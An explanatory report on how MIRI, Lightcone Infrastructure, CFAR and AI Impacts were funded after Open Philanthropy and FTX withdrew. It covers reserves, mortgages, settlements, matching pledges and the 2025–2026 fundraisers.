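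Holding so much money in investments was risky. In 2022, MIRI's reserves fell by about $2.4 million more than the gap between its spending and its income. The most likely cause is a fall in the value of its investments, which were mostly stocks and bonds. If so, MIRI lost more on its investments that year than it received in donations.

If MIRI had spent the same amounts without the two cryptocurrency gifts, it would have run out of money before the end of 2023, though it would presumably have raised funds or cut staff first. Either way, it would have had to persuade donors to fund its change of strategy while it was still working out the new one.

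### Spending and the changes of strategy

MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. It began scaling back its alignment research late that year and reconsidered its strategy during 2021 and 2022. Spending fell to $5.3 million in 2022, the lowest since 2018.

*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (Vermeer, 2024) says MIRI had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI thought extinction was extremely likely unless governments cooperated to suspend the most advanced AI research, so it began moving into public communication and policy in 2023 and spent much of 2024 hiring for the new teams.

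MIRI's spending had risen again to $6.9 million by 2023, and it expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The change of direction therefore saved money only for a while, since MIRI was now spending about as much on warning people about superintelligence as it had spent at its peak on trying to make it safe.

MIRI moved away from research gradually. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who worked on the results that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, were still among its highest-paid employees in 2024. In 2025 MIRI said it was supporting a small amount of technical alignment research. For 2026 it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, but most of the research was now about governance, such as how countries could verify a halt to AI development.

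MIRI's reserves let it change strategy without first persuading a funder. Open Philanthropy had paid for alignment research, and MIRI had described Buterin's gift as a contribution to its research program. Donors who thought they were paying for mathematics partly paid for a public campaign. That isn't improper if a gift allows general use, and MIRI was open about its new plans, but it meant that donors barely tested the new strategy for about two years.

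MIRI had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but decided against it because it still had just over two years of reserves. Vermeer, then MIRI's deputy chief executive, wrote in a post that MIRI didn't know how many of the people who had supported its research would also support its new work. He said raising money might be easier, since the case for the new strategy was simpler, or so hard that MIRI would have to change its plans drastically. One reader commented that the post had very few details about what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed, and said it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

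### The fundraiser of late 2025

MIRI appealed to donors in December 2025. It wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million at its median 2026 budget of $8 million, and it expected to end the year with $10 million. It therefore set a target of $6 million and a more ambitious target of $10 million (MIRI, 2025).

SFF agreed to match the first $1.6 million in donations one for one, so donors would have to give $4.4 million for MIRI to reach its lower target of $6 million. MIRI told donors that it would receive SFF's money only if they matched it, but under SFF's published terms, about an eighth of the money did not depend on the fundraiser.

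MIRI had received only $514,853 before December 25, about a third of what it needed to collect the full match. It received $1,287,584 in the last week, including $582,427 on December 31. The final count was $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). With SFF's money, the total was about $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target.

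MIRI credited SFF with substantially increasing the effect of every contribution. Many donors gave more at the end to secure the match, but how much of this money the match brought in is unclear, because US charities often receive a large share of their donations in the last days of the year, when donors are thinking about taxes. MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million, which by that count was barely enough to collect the full match.

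The 155 donors who had given before provided 62 percent of the money, and 195 new donors provided the rest. This partly answered Vermeer's question, since a good number of MIRI's old supporters did accept the new strategy. MIRI called the fundraiser the strongest in its history and noted that cryptocurrency prices had been down for much of the last quarter, which may have discouraged some of its usual large donors.

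The fundraiser's result was still disappointing by MIRI's own standard. Afterward MIRI had roughly $13.4 million, enough for about 20 months at its planned rate of spending. Without SFF's contribution it would have had about $11.8 million, enough for almost 18 months. SFF's money helped, but MIRI could have stayed open in 2026 without it.

One reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a version of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought MIRI should publish a concrete list of its outputs and budgets for the previous several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept most of its research private because it feared the results could be dangerous, and wrote that this might be reasonable when asking a few wealthy donors for money but was a poor way to ask the public. The criticism is fair for the research years, because MIRI's tax filings give its total spending but don't show what each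 project cost or whether it succeeded.

### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of the money. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to reach the fundraiser's goal. Shortly afterward, Moskovitz gave $10 million, almost three times what the fundraiser had brought in.

MIRI said these gifts and the fundraiser had roughly tripled its reserves. By its earlier forecast, they would have raised reserves from $10 million to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its 2026 budget. MIRI said it could now be much more confident about hiring and carrying out ambitious plans.

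MIRI named Moskovitz as the donor and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. MIRI gave no reason for the gift. Moskovitz had said in 2024 that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, and MIRI is one of that community's oldest institutions. But by 2026 MIRI was mainly an advocacy organization working on a risk he had always considered important, so he may have judged it separately from the community.

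The Survival and Flourishing Fund added nothing for MIRI's own work in its main 2026 round, only money for projects that MIRI hosts.

### Was SFF the main funder?

By June 2022, MIRI had received almost $15 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $900,000 from SFF. SFF did not give enough after that to become MIRI's main funder. Total donations to MIRI from 2022 through 2024 equaled 18 percent of its spending, so it would have depended far more on its savings even if every donation had come from SFF.

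MIRI also publishes the total each donor has given over MIRI's history. The figures below are from its *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, except for the two marked with an asterisk, which are from MIRI's announcements.

| Donor | Total given to MIRI |
|---|---|
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor* | $16.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, personally* | $10.0 million |
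| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million |
| SFF | $3.4 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, listed separately from SFF | $1.6 million |
| BERI | $1.1 million |

MIRI's total for each donor includes matching money that the donor's gifts brought in, so it may be somewhat higher than what the donor paid. This may partly explain why MIRI's total for Open Philanthropy is $1.2 million more than the sum of the five grants. The known payments for AI Impacts would explain only a small part of the difference.

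A fairer test of Tallinn's importance would count every route by which his money could have reached MIRI. Some gifts that SFF recommended may appear under his own name in MIRI's list, and BERI's grants may also include his money. SFF, Tallinn and BERI together gave about $6.1 million, which is more than Buterin gave but well under half of what either Open Philanthropy or the anonymous investor gave.

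After Open Philanthropy's support ended, SFF was probably MIRI's most generous remaining grantmaker. Its offer in 2025 alone was about twice what the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant program associated with effective altruism, has given MIRI in total. But by then MIRI did not depend on grants.

Counting his personal gift together with their foundation's grants, Moskovitz and Tuna have given the most, about $23 million, or nearly seven times as much as SFF. This total assumes that Good Ventures paid the 2017 and 2019 grants in full.

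## What kept Lightcone Infrastructure open after two of its three largest funders left?

Unlike MIRI, Lightcone did not have large savings to live on. In early December 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank, planned to spend about $370,000 a month, and had already put off a $1 million payment on its conference campus. It stayed open because the campus earned more than Habryka had projected, individuals gave millions of dollars, the staff took large pay cuts, and Tallinn, who had lent Lightcone the money for the campus, waited for his interest. SFF's grants also helped, but they probably made up less than a third of the donations Lightcone received in 2025.

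### Open Philanthropy's last grants

Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes two grants awarded in September 2022 and worth $4.5 million over two years. The grants supported LessWrong and the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley.

Lightcone had opened the offices in 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks and effective altruism. Its staff ran the building, selected members from applications and organized fellowships for newcomers. In a 2024 application on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, Habryka wrote that established researchers felt overwhelmed by the newcomers, and that some young people idealized the researchers. Lightcone closed the offices and moved this kind of work to Lighthaven, where separate buildings share a courtyard. Two other workspaces for AI safety researchers, Constellation and FAR Labs, copied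 much of Lightcone's model.

Open Philanthropy's next award, in October 2023, was $2,960,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023). Of that, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did.

The division follows from Open Philanthropy's decision that spring to fund only LessWrong. The LessWrong money came to about $1.3 million a year, close to the $1.4 million that Habryka budgeted for LessWrong and related online work in 2024. The exit grant was much less generous and would have paid about four months of interest on the campus.

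The award should have lasted until about October 2025. But Lightcone was nearly out of cash ten months before that and expected nothing more from Open Philanthropy, so it had apparently spent the money early.

Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 ruled out a renewal, but Lightcone might not have received one otherwise. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone as a grantmaker, wrote that the withdrawal came before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety but had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. He also suspected that each extra dollar for LessWrong did much less good than the one before, because users write most of its content. The grants might therefore have shrunk even if Good Ventures had stayed.

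### The FTX settlement

In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2024 appeal to donors, Habryka wrote that FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued Lightcone over its FTX Future Fund grants and that Lightcone had settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received. Legal fees took another 15 percent of the grants. The grants must therefore have totaled about $3.4 million, of which Lightcone kept about $1.2 million.

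Habryka spent most of his energy in 2023 on the legal defense. The lawsuit made Lightcone a bad legal entity to house new projects, so he put off founding a research institute modeled on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

Lightcone couldn't easily have paid the settlement alone. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind SFF, provided the $1.7 million and treated most of it as an advance on future grants. Whenever SFF recommended money for Lightcone, Tallinn would pay half and keep the other half, until he had kept $1.29 million in total. Habryka called this "garnished" funding, after the practice of taking a debt out of someone's wages.

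The $410,000 gap between the two figures was in effect a gift. Habryka attributed it to complicated settlement negotiations, after which Tallinn thought the lower sum was fairer. Lightcone also had no fixed repayment date. If SFF had never recommended another grant, Lightcone would apparently have owed nothing.

### Lighthaven and its mortgage

Lighthaven is a former hotel in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone bought it for $16.5 million, renovated it for about $6 million and rents it out for conferences, training programs and retreats. Lightcone also bought a neighboring building for about $1 million and owns it outright.

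Tallinn's mortgage of about $20 million paid for the purchase and about $3.5 million of the renovation. The interest is $1 million a year, or 5 percent. Grants from SFF and Open Philanthropy covered most of the remaining renovation costs.

The campus is worth that much only to someone who wants to run it as a conference venue. Habryka guessed that most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and pay about $15 million. If he was right, a forced sale would fall about $5 million short of repaying the loan, and Tallinn could lose much of that. Tallinn therefore had a financial reason to want Lightcone to survive, apart from any belief in its work.

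Habryka had planned the Lighthaven campus when money was easier to get, and he never intended it to break even. FTX never paid for it directly but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. In hindsight, he thinks the project would have made sense without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk beforehand. The renovation also cost more than he had expected because the builders found a lot of water and mold damage.

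For 2024, he had projected that the venue would lose $800,000, with $800,000 in upkeep, $1 million in interest and $1 million in revenue. Upkeep came to $1.6 million and revenue to $1.8 million, so the loss was the same. He expected the campus to break even in 2025.

The table compares the budget Habryka gave donors in December 2024 with the results he reported a year later in Lightcone Infrastructure's next appeal.

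| 2025 | Budget | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, without interest | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest for 2025 | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Lighthaven's revenue | $2.55M | $3.2M |
| Lighthaven's loss | $0.05M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.85M | $1.7M |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Needed from donors | $2.9M | $3.1M |

Part of the rise in Lighthaven's costs may come from accounting, since the two sets of figures may divide core staff time differently. The total was close to the plan. About $300,000 of the campus's costs was property tax, from which Lightcone had applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while waiting, and the venue will have almost broken even in 2025.

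Customers renting rooms supplied about half of the $6.3 million that Lightcone spent in 2025, slightly more than all its donors combined.

Lightcone could probably have charged more for events. It asked organizations it already knew how much they would pay at most, estimated what the event would cost Lightcone, and set the price halfway between. If an event cost Lightcone $20,000 and the organizer would pay up to $40,000, the price was $30,000. One commenter on the 2024 appeal thought this was too polite for an organization close to bankruptcy, because regular customers would lose the whole benefit if Lighthaven closed and so should be willing to pay nearly their maximum to keep it open. Habryka had already said he expected to raise prices.

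Depending on customers is also risky. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, booked the campus for five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue, then decided to move to its own space. Habryka expected the move to help eventually, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer, but he didn't expect Lightcone to fully replace the bookings in 2026. He still projected that revenue would rise by $100,000 to $200,000.

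### Did the campus endanger LessWrong?

Several donors worried that money they gave for LessWrong would go to Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven. In late 2024, one reader gave $500 and wrote that he would have given more if he hadn't thought most of it would support the campus. Habryka replied that, leaving aside the postponed interest, the campus was expected to roughly pay for itself, and most of the budget gap came from LessWrong and Lightcone's general work. The reader doubled his donation.

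Another member of Lightcone's staff calculated it differently. He added the $1 million of postponed interest to the 35 percent of core salaries that went to Lighthaven, about $490,000, and got about half of the year's $2.9 million. The results for 2025 support his estimate, since Lighthaven's loss and the postponed interest together used $1.4 million, or 45 percent, of the $3.1 million that donors gave.

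In a normal year with one interest payment, Lighthaven's share would be much smaller. On the 2025 figures, it would have been $400,000 out of $2.1 million, or about a fifth. The campus was a burden in 2025 mainly because two years' interest fell in that year.

He also conceded that Lighthaven made Lightcone riskier, since many of its costs are hard to avoid. LessWrong's staff can take lower pay for a few months, as they did in 2024, but the cost of a $20 million loan doesn't fall in a bad year. Some donors wanted Lightcone to split into separate organizations so that they could support only one. One valued Lighthaven far more than LessWrong, and others felt the reverse.

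### The postponed payment

The interest for 2024 was due in early November. Lightcone negotiated a delay until March 2025, and a month after the original due date it had about a fifth of the money. (A footnote in the 2025 appeal dates the missed payment to 2023, which appears to be a slip, since the main text and the earlier appeal agree on 2024.)

Lightcone's one alternative was to borrow against the neighboring building, but Habryka found that commercial lenders disliked lending to nonprofits and offered bad terms. The delay was effectively a short $1 million loan from Tallinn when Lightcone would have struggled to borrow anywhere else. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a small grantmaking program associated with effective altruism, arrived in mid-2025 and let Lightcone make the payment without a bank loan.

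Tallinn's mortgage may also be cheap. Habryka didn't say what rate the banks quoted, but if a bank had charged 8 percent on $20 million, the interest would have been $1.6 million a year, and Lightcone would have needed another $600,000 from donors, about what SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2025 without conditions.

Lightcone paid Tallinn about $2 million in interest during 2025, more than it received from him through SFF grants, which were probably worth between $330,000 and $1 million. Counting only the grants therefore overstates how much he was giving, but he had also tied up $20 million in a building that few other people wanted to finance.

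### Cutting costs

Lightcone cut its spending less than Habryka's figures suggest. He wrote that it went from spending $8 million a year to $3 million as its funders left. Apart from the construction of Lighthaven, Lightcone spent an average of only about $2.3 million a year from 2020 to early 2023, so much of the $8 million was probably for renovation, which would have ended anyway. Lightcone's total costs were also higher than the $3 million, which matches what it needed from donors after subtracting what Lighthaven earned.

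In December 2024 a commenter asked whether Lightcone had considered halving its salaries, since the budget set aside $1.4 million for six core staff. Habryka answered that pay had already averaged half its normal level for the previous six to eight months, and that he had given up his own salary entirely. He had also donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023.

Half pay for seven months would save about $400,000 at the budgeted payroll, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's exit grant. Lightcone's normal policy was already to pay staff about 70 percent of what they could earn in industry. Habryka didn't think the lower pay was sustainable, and he expected to lose people if it continued.

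### Habryka's one-sixth

In the 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated that only a sixth of Lightcone's earlier institutional funding was still available. He treated its three large funders in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF, as equal. Two had gone, which left one-third of the funding. Tallinn was keeping half of each SFF recommendation to recover the settlement money, which reduced the remainder to a sixth.

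He called this "extremely" rough, and it is. It assumes that SFF would go on recommending as much as before. It also treats the withheld half as lost, though Lightcone had already received that money as an advance on its grants when Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corp paid the settlement. The withholding was also temporary and would end once SFF had recommended $2.58 million, half of which is $1.29 million.

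For an organization with $200,000 in the bank, though, it made little practical difference whether money was lost or had already been spent on a settlement. The sixth is a reasonable estimate of the new cash Lightcone could expect from its old institutional funders, but a poor estimate of its total income, because it leaves out individual donors and customers, who turned out to matter most.

Other institutions couldn't easily fill the gap. Programs run by AI companies and by ARIA, a British government research agency, paid for research but not for the places where researchers meet or publish. Because Habryka worked part-time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightcone had never applied there or to the EA Infrastructure Fund by the end of 2024. He hadn't felt comfortable seeking money from Lightspeed Grants either, because Lightcone ran it. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone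 a grant in 2025, but its leadership was changing, and Habryka expected the new leaders to worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

### Recusals

Habryka also complained that, historically, about half of SFF's recommenders were recused from judging Lightcone. He and his staff have many friends among the people SFF recruits, and he described SFF as quite strict about recusals.

Recusals reduce the amount that can go to Lightcone. Suppose six recommenders each have $1 million to direct and would each give Lightcone $200,000, for a total of $1.2 million. If three of them were recused, the other three would give $600,000, and might give somewhat more because they would see that Lightcone still needed money.

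The loss could be more than half if the recused recommenders are also the ones who most admire Lightcone's work, which seems likely, since people often like their friends' work. But this is also the best argument for recusal, because if Lightcone's friends could vote for it, nobody could tell whether a large grant reflected its work or its friendships. SFF had another reason to be careful, since Lightcone had built much of the software SFF uses to make grants.

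Recusals were already reducing Lightcone's grants when SFF was one of its three largest funders, so they don't explain its trouble after 2022. Tallinn could also have made up for them in his final adjustments if he thought they had cost Lightcone too much.

### How the match worked

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone, but much of this may not have reached Lightcone as cash. SFF's table of grants lists $500,000 of it as a matching pledge and $150,000 as a speculation grant, an advance that SFF makes before a round ends.

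In December 2025 Habryka told donors that SFF would match gifts up to $2.6 million at 12.5 percent. Lightcone had applied for a 25 percent match, which on $2.6 million would be $650,000, exactly the sum of the pledge and the speculation grant. SFF had made some of that round's advances conditional on matching, apparently including Lightcone's. That leaves $661,000 with no matching condition.

SFF pledged $250 for every $1,000 that someone donated. Lightcone received $125 of that, and Tallinn kept the other $125 toward the settlement money Lightcone owed. If donors gave the full $2.6 million, Lightcone would collect $325,000 from SFF and reduce its debt by the same amount.

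| SFF's 2025 recommendation | Recommended | Paid to Lightcone | Kept toward the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching condition | $661,000 | $330,500 | $330,500 |
| Match, if donors gave $2.6 million | $650,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 |
| Total | $1,311,000 | $655,500 | $655,500 |

Habryka confirmed the halved rate in his post but didn't give the $661,000 figure or say how Tallinn treated it, so the first row assumes the same rule applied. The $655,500 is about half of the $1.29 million Tallinn meant to recover. Habryka wrote that if the fundraiser met its target, Lightcone would be very close to receiving its SFF grants in full again, so earlier recommendations must have repaid most of the other half.

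The match added 12.5 cents to each dollar given to Lightcone, much less than MIRI's one-for-one match that winter. It probably persuaded few people to give, though Habryka also presented the end of the withholding as a reason to donate.

SFF's table can also overstate Lightcone's own funding. It lists Lightcone as the receiving charity for four further grants, totaling $1,197,000, to the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell and to the projects AI Lab Watch and Missing Measures. Lightcone acted as their legal host and mostly charged no fee. The money sent to "Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc." adds up to about $2.5 million, nearly four times the most that Lightcone could keep for its own work from that round.

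### Individual donors and the two fundraisers

Donations from individuals were already keeping Lightcone running in 2023, while it still had money from Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. With Habryka's own donation, these gifts came to $2.45 million, a little less than the two-year award Open Philanthropy made that October.

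Lightcone at first found it harder to raise money from the wider public. In 2024 it was moving out of the Center for Applied Rationality, its legal home until then, and into its own charity. It sought $1 million on Manifund, and about a year later had raised $82,005 there. Several donors gave between $10 and $200, and the largest gifts were $5,000.

The December 2024 appeal on LessWrong did far better, probably because it reached people who used the site every day. Lightcone asked for $3 million. Habryka told readers that the first million would keep it open until May, the second until the November interest payment, and the third until the end of the year. The user drethelin gave $150,000 at the start and had a garden at Lighthaven named after him. Lightcone promised a plaque on a bench to anyone who gave $1,000, then raised the amount to $2,000 when benches began to run out.

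Lightcone's fundraiser raised just over $2 million, about a third less than Lightcone wanted, and that total included shares in private companies that Lightcone still had to sell. Grants in the middle of 2025 closed the gap. Lightcone's total donations for the year came to about $3.1 million, so about $1.1 million came from SFF, the EA Infrastructure Fund and everyone else who gave outside the fundraiser. SFF therefore probably gave no more than a third of the total, and could have given as little as a tenth if its only contribution was half of the $661,000.

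By December 2025 Lightcone again had less than a month of funding left. Habryka asked for $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. With $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the neighboring building, which would add about $70,000 a year in interest. With less than that, he expected to close Lightcone, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere safe for LessWrong's archive. He didn't want to run the site on a much smaller budget.

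Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that the organization had received $1,457,155 through one donation site by June 2026, only $57,000 more than the minimum. This figure excludes gifts sent by other routes, such as bank transfers and shares, so the real total was probably higher. SFF's match on this amount would add about $182,000, for roughly $1.64 million. Even so, Lightcone was close enough to the minimum that it could have had to close or find another lender if a few large donors had changed their minds.

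The main sources of money, with dates, were these:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million over two years |
| 2023 | Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb | $2 million |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2.96 million over two years |
| Winter 2024–25 | Public fundraiser | Just over $2 million |
| 2025 | Lighthaven's customers | $3.2 million |
| 2025 | SFF, paid by Tallinn | About $330,000, before any match |
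| From December 2025 | Public fundraiser | $1.46 million on one site by June 2026 |
| 2026 | SFF, paid by Moskovitz | $3.0 million |

The 2026 grant was about nine times what SFF paid Lightcone outright from its 2025 round, and one and a half times what Lightcone said it needed for the year. The agreement to withhold half of each grant covered Tallinn's donations, so it presumably didn't apply to Moskovitz's.

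## What happened to the smaller organizations in the same position?

Few of the smaller organizations were in quite the same position as MIRI or Lightcone. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) received its last general grant from Open Philanthropy in February 2020 and stopped running regular workshops soon afterward, mostly for other reasons. AI Impacts probably received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy as late as August 2023. The agent foundations researchers outside MIRI may never have had a large funder.

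### The Center for Applied Rationality

From 2012 through early 2020, CFAR ran about 60 immersive four-and-a-half-day workshops, according to CFAR (2025). It taught techniques such as "double crux", where two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Total attendance at programs of that length was about 1,900, counting repeat visits. Anna Salamon, a co-founder who now runs CFAR, wrote in its December 2025 appeal that most donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought CFAR would help in some other way.

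Open Philanthropy had a similar motive in 2016, when it granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. It wrote that CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected, and set aside $720,000 of the grant to improve them through higher salaries, new operations staff and outsourced accounting. It made the grant anyway because CFAR seemed good at drawing talented people into work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's staff believed, for instance, that the workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

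Another of CFAR's successes was a 2015 summer program that found researchers for MIRI. By the time Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant, it had finished its critical review of MIRI's research and thought recruiting for MIRI was worth substantially less than it had guessed, which lowered its estimate of CFAR.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in January 2018. It wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* that CFAR had largely met its targets for improving its organization, and that it would now judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programs improved people's careers. In February 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)*, Open Philanthropy made a $375,000 exit grant, which it expected to provide about a year of operating support. MIRI received $7.7 million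 the same month. CFAR may have failed to produce the evidence about careers, but Open Philanthropy's short description of the grant doesn't include a reason for leaving.

Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR, worth $4,314,000 in all.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | $304,000 | SPARC, a summer program for talented high school students |
| 2016 | $1,035,000 | General support, including $120,000 for a European version of SPARC |
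| May 2017 | $340,000 | The European summer program |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC |
| February 2020 | $375,000 | General support (exit grant) |
| August 2022 | $700,000 | SPARC |

Nearly half of the total was for teenagers' summer programs, which Open Philanthropy kept funding after the exit grant. The last SPARC grant, which Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* dates to August 2022, was almost twice the size of the exit grant. The European program became independent of CFAR, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $510,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support*. So in 2020 Open Philanthropy was ending its support for CFAR's adult workshops, not for everything CFAR had started. SPARC lost its support later, when Good Ventures withdrew more widely from the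 rationality community.

SFF replaced the general support almost at once. In the first half of 2021, about when the exit grant would have run out, SFF recommended that Tallinn give CFAR $1,207,000. It was the largest sum in the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and larger than any single grant CFAR had received from Open Philanthropy. Another $1,055,000 in the round was for LessWrong and only passed through CFAR.

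By June 2022 CFAR had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million from SFF and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. So SFF became the main institutional funder of the work that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding. Of all the organizations that lost Open Philanthropy's money, CFAR best fits the usual story about SFF.

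But SFF's money didn't keep the workshops going. The pandemic had interrupted them, and Salamon had changed her mind about the organization. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time, and had judged participants mostly by whether they might work on AI safety, donate or spread CFAR's ideas. Staff had worked more than 60 hours a week, and many instructors had a very hard time. CFAR describes what followed as "narrative bankruptcy" and about five years of hibernation.

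During those years CFAR still gave small grants to projects related to rationality and kept a house in Bodega Bay, California, that it uses for events and rents to other groups. In autumn 2022 it held four free workshops in the Czech Republic, its first full-length ones since the lockdowns, according to CFAR's own history. Tallinn's largest grant therefore arrived in a year when CFAR held no regular workshops. SFF seems to have helped keep CFAR in existence while its founders decided whether they still believed in it.

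### CFAR's return

CFAR taught a short program at a summer camp in June 2025, then held its first full workshop of the new series that November and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two-thirds of the material comes from the old curriculum. All instructors now work part-time for hourly pay, partly because Salamon thinks this is healthier for them and partly so that CFAR can close without ruining anyone's life. CFAR charges between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, compared with a flat $3,900 before 2020.

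The November workshop still lost about $28,400. In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for around four months, and expected these net costs in 2026:

| 2026 | Expected net cost |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Bodega Bay house, after rentals and savings on CFAR's own events | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Four workshops, after fees | $130,600 |
| Developing the curriculum | $25,000 |
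| Total | About $248,000 to $278,000 |

On these figures, CFAR was $119,000 to $149,000 short of what it needed for the year. It asked for $200,000 to get through 2026 comfortably and set a lower target of $125,000. It also expected some money from SFF, probably as a matching pledge, "in about a week".

CFAR's grants from SFF had become much smaller by then. CFAR reported on the donation site Manifund that it received $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025 and $166,000 from a private donor in the next quarter. CFAR isn't on SFF's list of recommendations for 2025, so the $150,000 probably came as a speculation grant or from SFF's Initiative Committee. In the 2026 round, SFF recommended $5,000 for CFAR, less than 0.5% of the 2021 grant.

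The fundraiser fell short of its goal. CFAR had planned about four workshops for 2026 but scheduled only two, the January one and another from September 30 to October 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area. If each workshop loses as much as CFAR predicted, dropping two saves about $65,000.

CFAR can probably survive without SFF. Salamon wrote that it would likely continue even if nobody donated, because in an emergency it could sell the Bodega Bay house and operate on the proceeds for a few years. She was more worried about running an organization that nobody wanted. If the new approach can't pay for itself, she plans to close CFAR rather than go back to the old way of raising money.

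The old approach had attracted both large funders. CFAR used to tell donors, with some justification, that its workshops brought people into AI safety. Salamon now says that CFAR isn't trying to recruit anyone for that work or to steer how AI turns out. She is also wary of donors who see CFAR as an efficient way to do good.

SFF spends most of its money on AI safety, so it would be surprising if it had kept giving at the 2021 level after that. At least one recommender had another reason to give less. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that, as an SFF recommender, he had again given low priority to developing talent and other indirect work because he expected others to favor it. Even a recommender who liked CFAR's workshops would put them in that category.

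Some former staff didn't want the workshops back. In a comment on the announcement, Duncan Sabien, who left CFAR in 2019 after directing its curriculum, wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He said some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, and he didn't trust the new team to look after people who had made themselves vulnerable. He thought that for more than 95 percent of participants this hadn't seemed to be a problem. He declined to give details, and another commenter objected that CFAR couldn't answer such a general charge.

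Salamon had already made a similar complaint about the old workshops, which gives it some weight. She believes the November workshop didn't have the problem, but her evidence is mostly her own impressions, her colleagues' impressions and the exit surveys. Sabien had no contact with CFAR after 2019 and didn't claim to know what the new workshops were like. A donor who didn't know them personally would have trouble deciding between them, and CFAR may have lost some donations as a result.

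### AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, has much simpler finances, although its grants go through MIRI. *General Support of AI Impacts*, a page on the grant-compiling website Longterm Wiki, has the dates and amounts of most of the grants but doesn't name each funder. Two match known grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Four others have titles in Open Philanthropy's style, so they probably came from there too.

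| Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | Probably Open Philanthropy |
| June 2018 | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Late 2019 | $70,000 | SFF |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | Good Ventures |
| First half of 2021 | $303,000 | SFF ($221,000 from Tallinn, $82,000 from McCaleb) |
| June 2022 | $365,000 | Probably Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | $250,000, to repeat its survey of AI researchers | Unknown |
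| August 2023 | $620,000 | Probably Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | $345,000, for the survey | Probably Open Philanthropy |
| Second half of 2023 | $341,000 | SFF ($179,000 from Tallinn, $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute) |
| 2026 | $351,000 | SFF |

If the attributions are right, Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts about $1.5 million and SFF gave it about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy's two grants in August 2023 would total $965,000, nearly three times what SFF recommended in the same half-year. No grant on the list is labeled "exit grant", and AI Impacts wasn't among the groups Todd said Good Ventures had stopped funding. At least until 2023, AI Impacts had two large funders and had not lost either.

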